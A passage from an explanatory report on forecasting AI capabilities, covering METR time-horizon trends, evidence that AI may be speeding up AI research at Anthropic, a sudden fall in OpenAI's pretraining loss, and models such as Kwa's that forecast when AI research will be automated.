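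The uncertainty in k carries over to these figures in full, and public data do little to reduce it. In Costa's sample of 62 AI systems, only seven had both a METR horizon and an estimate of training compute. Of the 27 closed systems, 19 had no compute estimate, including every one released in 2026. Of the 71 quantitative results he counted, 52 came from METR's current suite, so an error in that suite could affect most of them.

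### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

AI that does AI research could make progress accelerate, because each better model would help find the next improvement sooner. The best current evidence comes from METR's study inside Anthropic between August and October 2026, which found faster growth on Anthropic's version of the ECI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the study's broader conclusion that, on well-specified tasks, Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, though METR wouldn't be surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

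METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, but EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) notes that METR had no decisive evidence on this and that Anthropic's staff disagreed. AI systems also hadn't yet done major, high-impact parts of model training on their own. Outsiders can't check METR's reasoning because of Anthropic's redactions.

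Cotra (2026), who had no part in the study, works out what a doubled pace would imply in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Capability depends on both compute and algorithms, so if compute growth hasn't sped up, algorithms must be improving more than twice as fast. Allowing for uncertainty about the speed-up and its cause, she uses a factor of two to three. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, output rises with the square root of labour, so a two- to threefold gain requires four to nine times the labour. Ideas also get harder to find once researchers have used the easy ones, so she puts the labour required at about tenfold.

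Anthropic staff gave estimates as high as twelvefold in informal polls, but METR gave these little weight because the staff had thought about them only briefly. Cotra argues that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads within a year to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best people at nearly all cognitive work.

Her conclusion holds only if AI caused the speed-up and the speed-up keeps growing. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024 by a pseudonymous writer, questions whether AI caused it. On the public ECI, OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, while Anthropic's showed no such change until late 2025. The frontier as a whole did not speed up twice. Anthropic may simply have had its jump from reasoning training a year later than OpenAI.

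METR's finding about compute weakens that explanation if the jump required compute to grow faster, but not if it came from better training methods. Mowshowitz (2026) replies in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a single step is plausible only for public models, and that Anthropic's internal models show continuing acceleration. In 2027, Anthropic's pace should keep rising if its gains are compounding, but settle at its new level if the change was a late one-off.

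### The sudden fall in pretraining loss

A second METR study, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, was published in late November 2026. A base model assigns a probability to each next piece of a text, and its pretraining loss is lower when it gives the actual text higher probabilities. OpenAI published this measure for 13 of its models since GPT-3.5, using text from its own code that it had kept out of training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found that the loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since, or 7.1 times as fast.

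In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the pseudonymous forum user gw suggests that the new, steeper slope is mostly OpenAI catching up. On this account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then solved the problem, so two years of ordinary research took effect at once in a model of about March 2026, and larger training runs followed. If this is right, the steep stretch should end when OpenAI has caught up, and a forecaster who extended the slope beyond that point would predict too much progress.

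Broader measures give some reason for caution. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that neither the ECI nor the MCI, another capability measure, shows the break in trend seen in the loss. In a lightly reviewed note, METR hypothesizes that this is because models differ in how well they use additional output, which would affect test scores but not loss.

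In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, finds loss useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but notes that it leaves out reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn skills such as writing code and solving science problems. The difference between GPT-4o and o3 shows how much a forecast from loss alone could miss. So a sevenfold change in the rate at which loss falls shouldn't lead to a sevenfold change in the forecast for time horizons.

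### Forecasting the drivers instead of the score

Because these drivers can change separately, some forecasters model them directly. Kwa's model has eight parameters and asks when AI will be able to do 99% of AI research and development. Its two main equations are

S′ = (L / (1 − f))^α · F^ζ · S^(1−β)

f = σ(v · (ln(F · S) − ln E)).

S is the efficiency of the algorithms and S′ is how fast it grows. L is the number of human researchers, F is compute, and f is the share of research tasks that AI can do. E is the combined level of compute and efficiency at which AI can do half the tasks.

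The first equation describes research. As AI takes over a share f of the tasks, people concentrate on the rest, so they get twice as much done at f = 50% and a hundred times as much at 99%. The exponents α and ζ set the returns to labour and compute, while β makes further improvements harder to find. In the second equation, better algorithms feed back into research by increasing f at a speed set by v.

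Kwa assumed that AI could do 25% to 50% of the tasks in January 2026. He also assumed that compute would grow 2.6-fold a year and the number of researchers would double yearly until 2029, with much slower growth after that. His median date for 99% automation was in 2032. Faster-growing difficulty (β) and slower automation (v) delayed that date most. He suspects that any reasonable model would predict AI that does research better than humans before 2036, unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it.

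That confidence is hard to test. Kwa spent about 15 hours on the project, and he doubts that anyone could check the model against earlier years, because AI did so little research before 2025. The model also fits the results of METR's Anthropic study poorly. If labour's exponent α is 0.35, the top of Kwa's range, doubling the pace of algorithmic progress takes a sevenfold increase in research labour, which means AI doing about 86% of the tasks. A rise from 50% or less to 86% in ten months would be far faster than the model predicts. Either AI caused less of Anthropic's speed-up than METR guesses, or the model's inputs were already too conservative.

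The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, uses a more detailed model with 33 parameters. The model treats coding and "research taste", the skill of choosing what to try, as separate abilities, and it also forecasts superintelligence. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) forecasts full coding automation three to five years later than the project's previous model did, largely because the project expected smaller research gains from AI before that point. METR's estimate for Anthropic is evidence against that lower expectation.

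Kwa admires the AI Futures model's detail but objects to how heavily it depends on time horizons. One of its parameters, much like the 10% in the example above, controls whether successive doublings get easier. He says changing that parameter alone could move the forecast for full coding automation from 2028 to 2049. He thinks time horizons are too poorly defined to settle the parameter's value and prefers direct estimates of how much AI helps researchers.

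Plain extrapolation avoids most of these inputs, and forecasters can check its accuracy within months. That is a strong argument for using it on targets a year or two away, because the drivers seldom change much in that time. Over five or ten years the drivers almost certainly will change, and a forecaster using a driver model at least has to say how, though the resulting date may be no more accurate if the model's inputs are guesses.

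### What experts add

Experts can weigh evidence that fitted curves leave out. They may also expect slower progress than even the long-run trend implies, as those in the Forecasting Research Institute's spring 2026 survey did for 8-hour horizons.

Such judgements can change quickly. In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, the author raised the probability of fully automated AI research and development by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%, but called these guesses unstable. The updated forecast isn't far from Kwa's median of 2032, although the two forecasters define automation somewhat differently.

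The same author expected 50% horizons of years to decades by the end of 2026 on fairly difficult software tasks that are easy and cheap to check. These horizons arrive much sooner than in the worked example, but they apply to a narrower set of tasks. A forecast of a "one-year horizon" could therefore come true in 2026 for easily checked software tasks and much later for METR's mix of tasks, even if nobody misjudged the pace.

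### From a test result to an economic event

The dates in the worked example are for a test score. An employer handing a month of work to an AI needs more than a 50% chance of success. The work may also depend on talking to clients or on knowledge that METR's newcomers didn't have. The workplace evidence shows that usefulness can trail test scores by amounts that vary between jobs.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object more generally that trends in capability can't show when AI will affect society. The timing also depends on decisions by companies, customers and regulators, which don't have to follow the doubling time. *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* makes a similar point about Mythos Preview, arguing that a new record on METR's tasks won't by itself persuade American companies to hand over control.

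This objection is sound against using the table above to forecast employment or economic growth. Such a forecast would need a separate estimate of the delay, with its own range. If the delay could be anything from one year to ten, that uncertainty would affect the forecast far more than whether horizons double every 89 or 196 days.

The objection is weaker for AI research itself. The companies that build the models can use them internally without waiting for outside customers, and have a strong reason to. Even there, a longer horizon is only indirect evidence, because the tasks people still have to do can delay the rest.

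### How much weight the older rate deserves

From GPT-3 to o1, the time horizon doubled about every 205 days, close to the 196 days METR finds for all models since 2019. Progress has been faster since then, and the faster trend Epoch AI found for reasoning models has held for almost two years. In a forecast for one or two years ahead, the rates since 2023 and 2024 should get most of the weight. The distribution above gives a one-in-ten chance that progress slows to the older pace or below, which seems about right.

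For targets in the 2030s, the older rate deserves more weight, perhaps a quarter to a third. The faster pace has depended on reasoning training and rapidly growing compute, and either source of growth could weaken by then. But progress won't necessarily return to the 2020 to 2024 rate. The early part of that estimate is based on few models, and developers used different methods then. The rate is most useful as an example of how fast the frontier can move when no new method has recently raised the pace.

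Progress could also be even faster than the 89-day doubling time implies if AI is already doing much of the work of improving AI. A forecaster who takes METR's Anthropic study seriously should assign some probability to this and revise that probability as Anthropic's later models show whether the pace is still rising.
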